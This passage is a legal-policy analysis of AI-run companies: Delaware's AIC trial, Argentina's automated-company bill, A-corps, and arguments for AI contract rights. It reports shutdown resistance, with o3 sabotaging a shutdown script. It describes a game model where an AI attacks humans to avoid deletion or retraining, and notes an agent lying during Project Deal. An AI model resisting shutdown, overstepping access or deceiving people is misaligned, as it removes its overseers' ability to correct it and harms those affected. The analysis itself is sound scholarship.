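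*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as manager and exactly one member. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm that leads the project with the state. The member must keep the company adequately capitalised and is otherwise liable for its debts only in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking. The company can't be a bank, and it must keep a log of its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test.

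The member doesn't have to be human. Under the draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), only entities organised in Delaware can apply for the trial programme, and individuals don't count as entities. The member will therefore normally have limited liability too, so people are protected twice from the AI company's debts. But an applicant must name an individual as its contact, show that both companies have enough capital, accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts and swear that it can shut the agent down. Ana couldn't swear that she could shut the agent down after leaving a company in the way Bayern describes.

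In WHYY's *Not putting brakes on*, David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania calls the new form "a solution in search of a problem", and Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might do. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, worries that it would protect powerful AI companies and their investors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). If it passes, the trial will run for 30 months.

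### States that deny personhood to AI

Other states have legislated in the opposite direction. A 2022 Idaho law bars granting personhood to AI, animals, objects or "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, land, water, plants and many other things. Legislators in Idaho and Utah were probably responding more to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals than to companies run by software.

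Idaho's law wouldn't stop Ana, because the legal person in Bayern's construction is the LLC, which became one when she registered it, and the software stays property. North Dakota's definition would prevent an AI system from becoming a member or manager wherever the law requires a person, but Bayern's company has no members or managers.

Utah's wording gives an opponent more grounds for a challenge. A creditor could argue that if a court enforces an agreement to obey software in everything, it is recognising the software as a legal person in practice. Bayern himself says his method gives software a close surrogate for legal personhood. The court could answer that it recognises only the company, which seems the more natural reading. Utah also treats a DAO as a legal person, so its legislators evidently didn't object to every company that runs on code.

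Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further. It would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, or in a similar role, and would void any such appointment. If Manfred is formally the manager of Aineko LLC, the bill would remove it. Bayern's operating agreement doesn't appoint anyone, but a judge could reasonably decide that software making all of a company's decisions is its manager in practice.

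A company's home state governs its internal affairs, so a company formed in Virginia might keep its software in charge and still sell to customers in Ohio. States could prevent this more reliably by requiring companies to dissolve after a set time without members and requiring every chain of ownership to end with a human. Nearly every state would have to adopt both rules, because Bayern's method needs only one state that permits it.

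A state has firmer control over the licences it issues, because a business needs them no matter where it was formed. Under a law that took effect in April 2026, Delaware itself won't license a "nonhuman entity" as a nurse or physician, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

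## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Bayern's company without members relies on gaps in US state laws, whereas Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants the law to allow companies run by AI. At the end of May 2026 his government sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), he announced in the Financial Times a few days later that Argentina would create a legal category of "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would operate.

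Milei wrote the article with help from Federico Sturzenegger, his minister for deregulation, according to QOSHE's *Milei’s proposal to allow ‘non-human corporations’ run by AI causes concern*. In it, he promised to leave AI unregulated, create the new kind of corporation and keep corporate tax low. Stevens (2026) quotes him in *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?* as saying that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required".

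The bill offers two legal forms that might fit this description: the "automated company" and a version of the DAO, a code-governed organisation that several US states already recognise. Both need more people than Milei's article suggests.

### The automated company

Article 14 of the government's 28 May draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), covers a company of any type that pursues its purpose through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, "without requiring employees or human resources for its ordinary operation". The company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its algorithms or AI agents cause to others. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same wording from the version that reached the Senate.

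Article 14 mostly gives automated companies a name. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that they already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. The rule on harm adds little, since companies already owe compensation out of their own assets. The article gives automated companies no tax break or lighter duties.

It is also unclear which companies would qualify. Andon Market would not, because it needs attendants every day. If Ana registered her mug shop in Buenos Aires, she would have no employees, but a warehouse firm would still pack the mugs. Hardly any company that ships goods would qualify if that firm's packers count as human resources, but almost any company could qualify by outsourcing its work if they don't. This matters little while the label carries no advantage, but it would matter a great deal if Congress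 later attached a tax rate to it.

Article 102 applies to every company, automated or not. Administrators, the equivalent of directors or managers, may use AI to run operations and make decisions. They remain as liable as before and must configure the system and supervise it and its results.

### DAOs

The bill's other new form is a company whose governance depends on a protocol, a set of technical rules such as a smart contract. A company that merely keeps its records on a blockchain doesn't qualify. Members hold shares as digital tokens, and a transfer takes effect when the network records it.

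DAOs have a stronger reason than automated companies to want a new law. Without a recognised legal form, a court may treat a DAO's token holders as ordinary business partners, who owe the group's debts personally. A federal court in California found this could happen to a DAO, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Under the Argentine draft, a registered DAO is liable with its own assets for its debts and for anything the protocol does automatically.

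In return, its members lose their anonymity. The protocol must allow only people or companies that have passed an identity check to acquire tokens, and it must keep every token linked to its holder. If the founders later remove that mechanism, the company dissolves automatically. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of the association Bitcoin Argentina, told CNA that he expected the blockchain world to have difficulty accepting this. The president's office replied that DAOs that prefer anonymity can continue outside the law, without its benefits.

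### The people the draft requires

| Role | Must it be a human? | What they risk | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of an automated company | A human, or a company that appoints one human to do the job | Paying for harm caused by their own fault or intent | 88, 92, 101 |
| Member of an automated company | No, another company can be the member | What they agreed to put in | 1, 18, 24 |
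| Legal representative of a DAO | Yes | Paying for harm caused by intent, abuse of their powers, or breaking the law, the bylaws or instructions | 257, 260, 262 |
| Promoter who founds a DAO | The draft says only "person" | The debts of setting it up, without limit, until registration | 261, 262 |
| Token holder of a DAO | No, but they must pass an identity check | What they agreed to put in, by default | 249, 259, 261 |

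Milei's remark about shareholders is therefore true in a narrow sense. An automated company needs at least one member who contributes something, but that member can be another company, as in any corporate group. His remark is more accurate for DAOs, because the founding document must name the promoter and the legal representative but need not name any members. It is unclear whether a DAO could exist with no members, since the draft's general definition of a company assumes at least one.

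Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, cites legal analyses of the draft to stress the promoter's unlimited liability. This liability is a smaller burden than it sounds, because it covers only the costs of forming and registering the company and ends on registration. The registry must answer simplified companies within 24 hours, and the rules for these companies also apply to DAOs by default, so the exposure might last only a few days. The word "person" probably also includes companies, because the draft says "human person" where it means a human.

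The requirement to have an administrator is more lasting. A company can hold the post, but it must appoint one human to carry out the duties, and a DAO can't hold it at all. A business therefore can't avoid relying on a human by appointing a company or a DAO. A company with a single administrator and no supervisory body must also name a substitute.

Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's computer science institute think the original bill would have let AI agents sit on boards instead of people, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Article 88 seems to rule this out, since only human or legal persons can be administrators and an AI agent is neither.

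The bill gives the researchers' view some support, however. The article on corporate boards refers only to "members". Article 2 lets a company's bylaws replace any of the law's rules except mandatory ones, which courts must interpret narrowly. A founder could argue that Article 88 is not mandatory, much as Bayern argues about the 90-day limit in US company law. A judge would probably disagree, because the rules on administrators' liability would then apply to nobody, but one more sentence in the bill would settle the question.

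Articles 20 and 21 of the draft also make hidden partners, and the people who front for them, personally liable for all of the company's debts. If an AI agent paid someone to pose as its company's owner, that person could lose everything they own.

### Who pays for the harm

Suppose Ana keeps the mug company, registers it in Argentina as an automated company and hires Bruno as its administrator. The scalded customer again wins $40,000 from a company that has $2,000.

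The customer can rarely make Ana pay, because she has limited liability. A court can disregard the company if she used it to break the law or to defeat other people's rights, even without proof of fraud. But Article 3 requires courts to use this power sparingly.

Bruno owes the remaining $38,000 only if his own fault or intent caused the harm. If 20 customers complained about loose handles and he never read the reports, he probably failed in his duty to supervise the system. If he checked the complaints every week and found nothing, he owes nothing and the customer bears the loss.

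In *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, Pessarini reports that the lawyer Pablo Serdán asks how anyone could prove malice or negligence when the decisions come from algorithms that have no will. Article 102 partly resolves this, because the customer can rely on Bruno's negligence without showing what the software intended. Evidence of that negligence is harder to get. The customer would need to know what Bruno saw and what he could have changed, and the university researchers warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a system got from an instruction to a result.

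Sturzenegger based the bill on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite-imaging company Satellogic. According to Pessarini, Kargieman's proposal included oversight bodies, insurance, a committee of humans who share the company's liability, and an off switch for the AI. The draft has none of these. Insurance would have helped most with the broken mug, since it could pay the customer even if Bruno had been careful. Under the draft's general rules, members can set the company's capital at any figure, so Ana doesn't have to keep more than $2,000 in it, and the company can stay judgment-proof.

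### Milei's case and Harari's reply

Milei compares the bill with the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credits with introducing limited liability. He said it "unleashed capitalism's full potential" (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). Limited liability makes people more willing to fund a risky voyage, and Milei expects it to attract AI businesses to Argentina, along with a promise to spare them "premature and poorly understood regulation". He repeated the offer of limited liability in New York in September, at the United Nations and to business audiences.

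The comparison works only where investors lack limited liability today. That may be true of DAOs but not of automated companies, because Argentine corporations already limit their shareholders' losses. The comparison also fits poorly with making human shareholders optional, since limited liability attracts investment by reassuring people who have savings to lose.

There is little evidence that investors will come. In July the president's office said that no company had committed any investment in connection with the bill. Maria Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires, had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs and expected the law to give them a more predictable framework. Lan Xuezhao, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, told CNA that founders care most about computing power, chips and energy, and that the bill alone was unlikely to make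 Argentina an AI hub. Months before the bill existed, OpenAI and Sur Energy had announced plans for a data centre costing up to $25 billion.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the same newspaper on 8 June. According to PYMNTS, he warned that legal status would give corporations run by non-human agents an all-purpose key, and that giving AI too much power might make companies less accountable. The metaphor fits because an AI agent that controls a company can use all of the company's legal capacities.

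Some other critics object to giving an autonomous AI legal personality, which the bill doesn't do. Oscar Soria, co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, told the news agency EFE that granting it would be irresponsible and dangerous. Under the draft, as in Bayern's construction, only the company is a legal person.

That distinction doesn't settle Harari's objection, since an AI could make all the decisions while the company held the rights. The required administrator partly answers it. Harari's warning is more convincing if the administrator signs whatever the system produces than if the administrator might have to pay for the system's mistakes.

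Experts in company law tend to find the bill less dramatic than either man does. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, calls it bold but says it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely". Yonathan Arbel, a US law professor who co-wrote a proposal for AI-run corporations, thinks Argentina could gain a huge competitive advantage. He suggests requiring a digital ID for AI agents, so that people and companies can tell which agent they are dealing with.

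### In the Senate

The Senate's committee on general legislation held its first hearing on 24 June. Sturzenegger argued that there was no reason to think companies run by AI would be less safe than others (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Alejandro Ramírez, the inspector general of justice, told senators that the reform would not change the existing rules on civil and criminal liability (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). The opposition demanded measures to make automated companies responsible and their decisions traceable. Critics also raised concerns about money laundering and job losses (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee did not vote on a report at the meeting.

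The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the governing bloc restarted the debate, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. That month the bloc's leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced that it wanted to amend the bill to define liability more clearly and require responsible humans in automated companies. The draft already required an administrator, so the amendment might do little more than clarify the wording, or it could go as far as Kargieman's jointly liable committee, which would cost owners and managers far more.

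Much of the opposition was unrelated to AI. At a hearing on 19 August, the official who runs La Pampa's company registry and La Rioja's inspector general of justice complained that the bill encroached on provincial powers, according to El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. The lawyer Eduardo Favier Dubois wanted the Senate to reject the bill and update the existing law. Duprat and another lawyer, Carlos Molina Sandoval, defended it, mainly for its faster ways of settling disputes between shareholders. The provincial senate of Corrientes also defended the provinces' powers in its *Resolución Nº 14*, which singles out articles on registration and digital records and leaves out Article 14. Argentina's national senators represent provinces, so these complaints may lose the bill more votes than Harari's article.

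Members of the lower house have a separate proposal, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Regime for Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility), which also covers automated companies and DAOs.

As of early December 2026, neither chamber has passed the government's bill. Milei called an extraordinary session of Congress for all of December, and the decree lists eleven matters Congress may consider, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno convocó a sesiones extraordinarias para tratar el Presupuesto 2027*. The list in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) includes the budget and electoral reform but not the company law. Impacto Castex's *Milei convoca al Congreso* describes Sturzenegger's initiatives as frozen since the government failed to repeal a land law.

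The law would take effect 180 days after publication. If the bill waits until ordinary sessions resume on 1 March 2027, nobody could register an automated company before late August 2027, even if both chambers passed it immediately.

### Why someone still has to answer

Milei's government wants companies that employ nobody, but its first draft still includes human administrators and representatives. One reason is that many penalties work only on people. Article 100 bars anyone convicted of theft or fraud from running a company for as long as ten years or more, and a court can send an administrator to prison. An automated company can only lose its money or be dissolved, and whoever runs the software can then register another one.

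Officials also need a person to deal with. If a DAO has to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its human representatives must serve as compliance officer. Suppliers need someone they can hold responsible for debts. If only a company with almost no assets is liable, a careful supplier will ask for payment in advance, which would make Argentina's new companies less attractive to the investors Milei is courting.

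Keeping a person answerable also costs an owner much less than employing staff. Article 100 doesn't limit how many companies one person may run. An administrator who worked 40 hours a week for 100 automated companies could give each one 24 minutes a week. The owners can normally dismiss an administrator at any time without giving a reason, so they can easily replace one who asks awkward questions.

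Liability pushes the administrator's fee up. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per year of causing harm for which a court makes the administrator pay $40,000. The expected cost is $400 a year per company, or $40,000 for all 100. A sensible administrator would add at least $400 per company to the price of their time, charge more for a badly behaved agent, and refuse the worst ones. Liability has this effect only if courts decide that 24 minutes a week per company is too little supervision. If they accept it, the fee will fall towards what an administrator would charge just to sign the documents.

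## The algorithmic corporation and contract rights for AI

Argentina's draft law makes a human administrator responsible for the software that runs an automated company. That helps the victim of a mistake only if they can find out whose software made it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect this to become difficult. To solve this, they propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run.

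Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue in their own right, because an AI that gains from trade has less reason to fight people.

### Which AI did it

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. Someone accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The small agents no longer exist, the mapping service they consulted blames its users, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

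AI systems lack two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, so that a court knows whose conduct to examine. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that did the harm.

The paper explains thick identity with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and pass her money to Betty before a court can take it. The law has to treat the twins as two agents if they are indifferent to each other and as one if they share all their goals. Copies of an AI system could also be indifferent to each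 other or share all their goals.

With thin identity alone, the law could target only the owner. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a law that could punish Walmart, but not the employee, for the employee's murderous rampage. Walmart may deserve blame if a manager could have prevented it, but only the employee knew the plan. The comparison fits an AI agent that conceals things or pursues its own goals, but it fits Luna's mistakes at Andon Market less well. Luna mostly lost track of things, and the people who built it were best placed to fix that.

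### Who holds the keys and the money

An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to be identifiable humans and disclose who they are when they form it. They would have limited liability.

Suppose Ana turns her mug shop into an A-corp. She gives the AI agent that manages it a master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures nobody else can forge. Legally, an act counts as the company's only if a valid signature shows it. The manager can also issue tokens, which are weaker keys with limits on purpose, amount or time. One copy of the agent might get a token to read customers' e-mails, and another a token to order up to $1,000 of mugs before Friday. The supplier's software checks the signature and the limit against a public registry in a fraction of a second, and would reject an order for $5,000.

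Anything an AI signs within the limits binds the company, even if that AI has gone badly wrong. In DeMott's railcar case, a company did not have to pay for an order because the man who placed it had no authority to commit the company. An A-corp could not use that defence, because the law would not recognise any separate person inside it who could have exceeded their authority. The manager therefore has to be careful about whom it trusts with a token.

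The A-corp would also own the money and computing power that its AI systems need to run. The manager decides how to use them, but Ana can still take the profits as dividends or wind the company up. The authors accept that an owner has little natural reason to let an AI spend company money on its own goals, but they suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might still allow it as a kind of salary.

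### Why careful A-corps should survive

Every AI agent needs resources to achieve its goals, and it can't run at all without computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make AI managers cautious. In one example, a copy of an AI model wants to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy, which wants to book one to Copenhagen, asks to help run the company. The manager might let it compare car services to the airport, but not buy plane tickets. If it proved reliable, it could later get a token with broader permissions. Over time, the agents with real power in an A-corp should be those that share its goals, which makes the company a single agent in the thick sense.

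Some managers will misjudge which agents to trust. Agents with conflicting goals will then race to spend the company's money until it runs out. The A-corps that remain will be the ones that organised themselves well. Nobody outside the company has to know how many AI systems it contains or what goals they have.

This selection depends on owners letting bad companies fail, but Andon Labs kept Luna's shop open despite its losses, presumably because it was learning from the experiment. Selection also favours whatever keeps money in the company. Obeying the law does that only if breaking it is expensive, which it often isn't for a company with few assets.

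### The game between humans and AI

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts much as companies do. If an agent buys market data for a start-up and the seller never delivers, the agent may want to enforce the contract, but under current law the start-up has to bring the claim. An AI system that wanted something for itself would have no claim, and its owner could take whatever it earned, forbid it to make deals or delete it.

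Salib and Goldstein think this makes conflict likely once AI systems have goals that differ from their owners' and are strong enough to have some chance of winning. They model the conflict as a game between humans and AI, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

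| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If the humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Both would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other. Legal penalties wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted can't be made worse off by them.

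A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed could bring peace between humans and an AI, but the peace would be fragile. People could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better, which is assumed to shift 1,500 from the humans to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. The humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. If a one-sided attack paid 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split could keep the peace, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans would honour the right, since doing so costs them money.

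A contract in which each side promised not to attack would fail too, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small, ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In their game, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals until one attacks. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get by attacking.

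| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

For this the AI needs the right to make contracts, own what it earns, and sue anyone who damages it or its property. Salib and Goldstein think it probably doesn't need political rights such as voting.

### How long the trade has to last

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack. Peace therefore depends on each side trusting the other to keep it. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, trading is better only if a player thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to trade. If it is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to one in six.

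The model also ignores discounting, so a deal in ten years counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general just mean that peace needs more deals, but that is true only if the players are very patient. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 in total, and attacking is worth more. For peace to hold, the value can fall by at most 0.06% per deal, or about 20% a year at one deal a day.

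A risk that the relationship will end has the same effect as discounting future gains. In this model, an AI making one deal a day would do better to attack if it expected more than about a one-in-five chance each year of being switched off. The authors note that these numbers are only illustrative. But peace depends on both sides expecting a long and valuable future of trade, and the more either side could gain by attacking, the longer that future has to be. That gain probably grows as trade makes both sides richer and AI systems become more capable.

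Salib and Goldstein support the argument with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Also, none of these groups could replace the other's workers with copies of its own members, as AI systems might.

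### What people would have to sell

Trade between people and an AI lasts only if people have something the AI wants to buy. They could sell resources, but once the AI owned those resources, they would have to sell their labour.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AI at some tasks for a while. In the longer term, they place their hope in comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse than you at everything can still be profitable. For example, Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work.

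An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it may run short of computer chips. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might then pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling robots would take up chips it could use to find primes. If it were short of energy instead, people would compete with it for that energy. The authors say such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

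Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage or work for everyone. If the AI offers $2 an hour for server maintenance because the computing time saved is worth no more than that, people may be unable to live on it. The game treats humanity as a single player, but an AI might need only 10,000 technicians and have no economic reason to keep the peace with anyone else.

### A $50,000 company and a $10 million accident

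Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 in assets manages computer networks for other businesses. Each year it has a 1% chance of making a mistake that causes $10 million of harm, for example by shutting down a hospital's systems. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 1% of $50,000, or $500. The victims bear the other $99,500.

Suppose also that the company could halve the risk by spending $20,000 a year on testing. This would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing, but the company itself would save only $250.

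| Rule | What victims can collect | Expected yearly cost to company and owner | What they save by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, $50,000 in assets | $50,000 | $500 | $250 |
| Minimum capital of $1 million | $1 million | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Owner also liable, with $2 million | $2.05 million | $20,500 | $10,250 |
| Compulsory insurance for $10 million | $10 million | $100,000, plus the insurer's costs | $50,000, if the insurer can check |

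On these figures, only insurance makes the testing worthwhile. A minimum capital requirement would have to exceed $4 million to do the same. If the owners could earn three percentage points more by investing that money elsewhere, the requirement would cost them $120,000 a year. It also fails if the owners can pay the money out as dividends before the accident.

The effectiveness of owner liability depends on the owner's wealth. It would be least effective if the owner could be another company with few assets, but an A-corp's owner must be human.

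Insurance gives companies a reason to test their AI agents only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones and charge them less. Insurers have few past claims to use in estimating the risk, so some may refuse to cover AI agents or charge far more than $100,000. A company that couldn't afford the premium would have to close, which is usually the right result if it earns less than the damage it is expected to cause.

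Arbel and colleagues favour starting with limited liability, but want courts to hold owners personally liable when an A-corp has too little capital, when owners mix its money with their own, or when it hides a fraud. They also expect customers to avoid companies that couldn't pay for their mistakes, but note that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car didn't choose to deal with the company behind it.

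A 1966 New York case they cite shows how little courts may do about thinly capitalised companies. A man named Carlton was said to own ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and one of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian. The state's highest court held that splitting the fleet this way was not enough to make him personally liable. A robotaxi owner could likewise set up a separate A-corp for each car.

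The problem also affects Salib and Goldstein's proposal. They argue that once AI systems own property, courts can deter them from fraud and violence by threatening to take it away. Suppose an AI with $50,000 considers a fraud that would bring in $1 million, with a 50% chance of being caught and losing the proceeds and everything else it owns. The fraud gains it $475,000 on average, and it would have to own more than $1 million to be deterred. Deterrence through property therefore works best on rich AI systems, whose wealth would also make them harder for people to control.

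### The liability shield

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for some robots. That year Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published what is still the best-known case against the idea. They warned that people would use this status to avoid paying for harm. As one precedent, they cited the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that the council was a legal person separate from its members, so the governments didn't have to pay.

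This objection is stronger against an A-corp than against an ordinary company. An employee who injures someone at work is normally personally liable, so the victim can sue both the employee and the company. The AI systems inside an A-corp have no legal identity, so the victim can sue only the company. The owner can also truthfully say that they made none of the decisions, which makes it harder to show that they were at fault.

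Arbel and colleagues answer that limited liability doesn't remove all liability. Owners can lose their whole investment, and people who order a harmful act, or negligently create a system that causes harm, remain responsible for it. Limited liability also gives people a reason to register agents they might otherwise run anonymously. If owners abuse limited liability, Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold them liable more often or, in the end, abolish the limit.

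The reply is convincing for the anonymous swarm in the story, where an A-corp would give the victim someone to sue. It is much weaker for a company such as Waymo, which is already liable for its cars with its own assets and could only gain by moving the cars into A-corps. The law could deal with that case by ensuring that limited liability never reduces what the firm behind an agent would otherwise owe.

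### Punishing something that can't go to prison

Another objection is that penalties work on ordinary companies because managers don't want to lose their bonuses, their jobs or their freedom. An A-corp could still be fined, but it would have no such managers. Nobody can rely on its AI to fear a penalty, and if a court dissolves the company, the owner can put the same model in charge of a new one the next day.

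Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on fear or desire. An agent that pursues a goal and can foresee that a fine would leave it without computing power should choose another plan, whether or not it feels anything. They built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. That is fair evidence that a model can weigh a penalty it is aware of. But a rule won't deter an agent that has lost track of it, and Luna forgot the staff handbook it had written.

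Whether dissolving a company would deter its AI depends on what the AI treats as its own survival. In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with a script for shutting them down, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. Such models might care little about losing one A-corp if their copies ran a thousand others. Proponents of A-corps expect competition to favour agents that identify with their company, but nobody has observed this.

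Critics also worry that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict, and that courts resolve the conflicts through balancing and due process. A right against arbitrary shutdown could therefore coexist with the power to stop a rogue system. In Salib and Goldstein's game, however, the more readily people can use the off-switch, the shorter the future an AI can expect and the less it gains from keeping the peace.

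Finally, A-corps could grow rich enough to leave people with little influence, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits of automation will go to someone even without A-corps, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that voters can tax A-corps and share out the money. The experience of oil states gives reason to doubt that governments funded this way would keep listening to voters.

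The two proposals are also in tension. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI has a reason to keep trading because it keeps what it earns. An A-corp gives victims a human owner to pursue, but that owner can take everything the AI has earned, so the AI has much less reason to stay peaceful.

### Registries that tie agents to people

Agents can be tied to people without creating a new kind of company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry in which each AI system is a legal object anchored to one or more identified legal persons. Common technical standards such as MCP can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a tool, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

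In the proposed system, each agent has a digital legal document that sets out what the agent may do. Before each action, software checks it against that document and the relevant law. Cancelling the document ends the agent's authority, which the proposal calls a legal kill switch. The system provides thin identity, and the responsible person can't hide behind a company that exists only for the agent. It doesn't attempt thick identity, since the agent owns nothing that a court could take.

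Arbel and colleagues propose a registry of A-corps modelled on the certificates that web browsers use to check websites. Eventually, AI agents acting in public would have to present valid credentials, and businesses would have to check them. A business that didn't check could share liability for any resulting harm. Businesses would not normally learn who owns an agent, but investigators could find out, as they can with a credit card.

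A registry is most useful to insurers and to victims who don't know whom to sue. Blycha and colleagues warn that if legislators made deployers strictly liable without one, companies would have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. But they also discuss the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in which the state already knew whom to sue. California alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and a registry entry would not settle whether that is true.

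Arbel and colleagues expect that an AI that copies itself outside any algorithmic corporation would have trouble buying computing power, because a seller couldn't enforce a contract with it. But a seller who is paid in advance doesn't need an enforceable contract, and an AI system can hold digital currency without a bank. The duty to check credentials would therefore have to cover companies that rent out computers in every country where an agent could rent one.

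## Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace: AI agents buying and selling for people

Salib and Goldstein's peaceful trade requires AI systems that own things. Today's agents trade on people's behalf, and two experiments from 2025 tested how well they do it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of the company's staff. In Magentic Marketplace, a Microsoft simulation, agents ordered meals from fictional restaurants.

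### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. For a week the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. Afterwards the employees met to hand over the goods, and Anthropic paid out each person's balance as a gift card.

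The agents listed more than 500 items and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the employees rated the deals at about 4 on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Because the interviews were short, the agents had to guess a lot. One bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, claimed to have just moved house.

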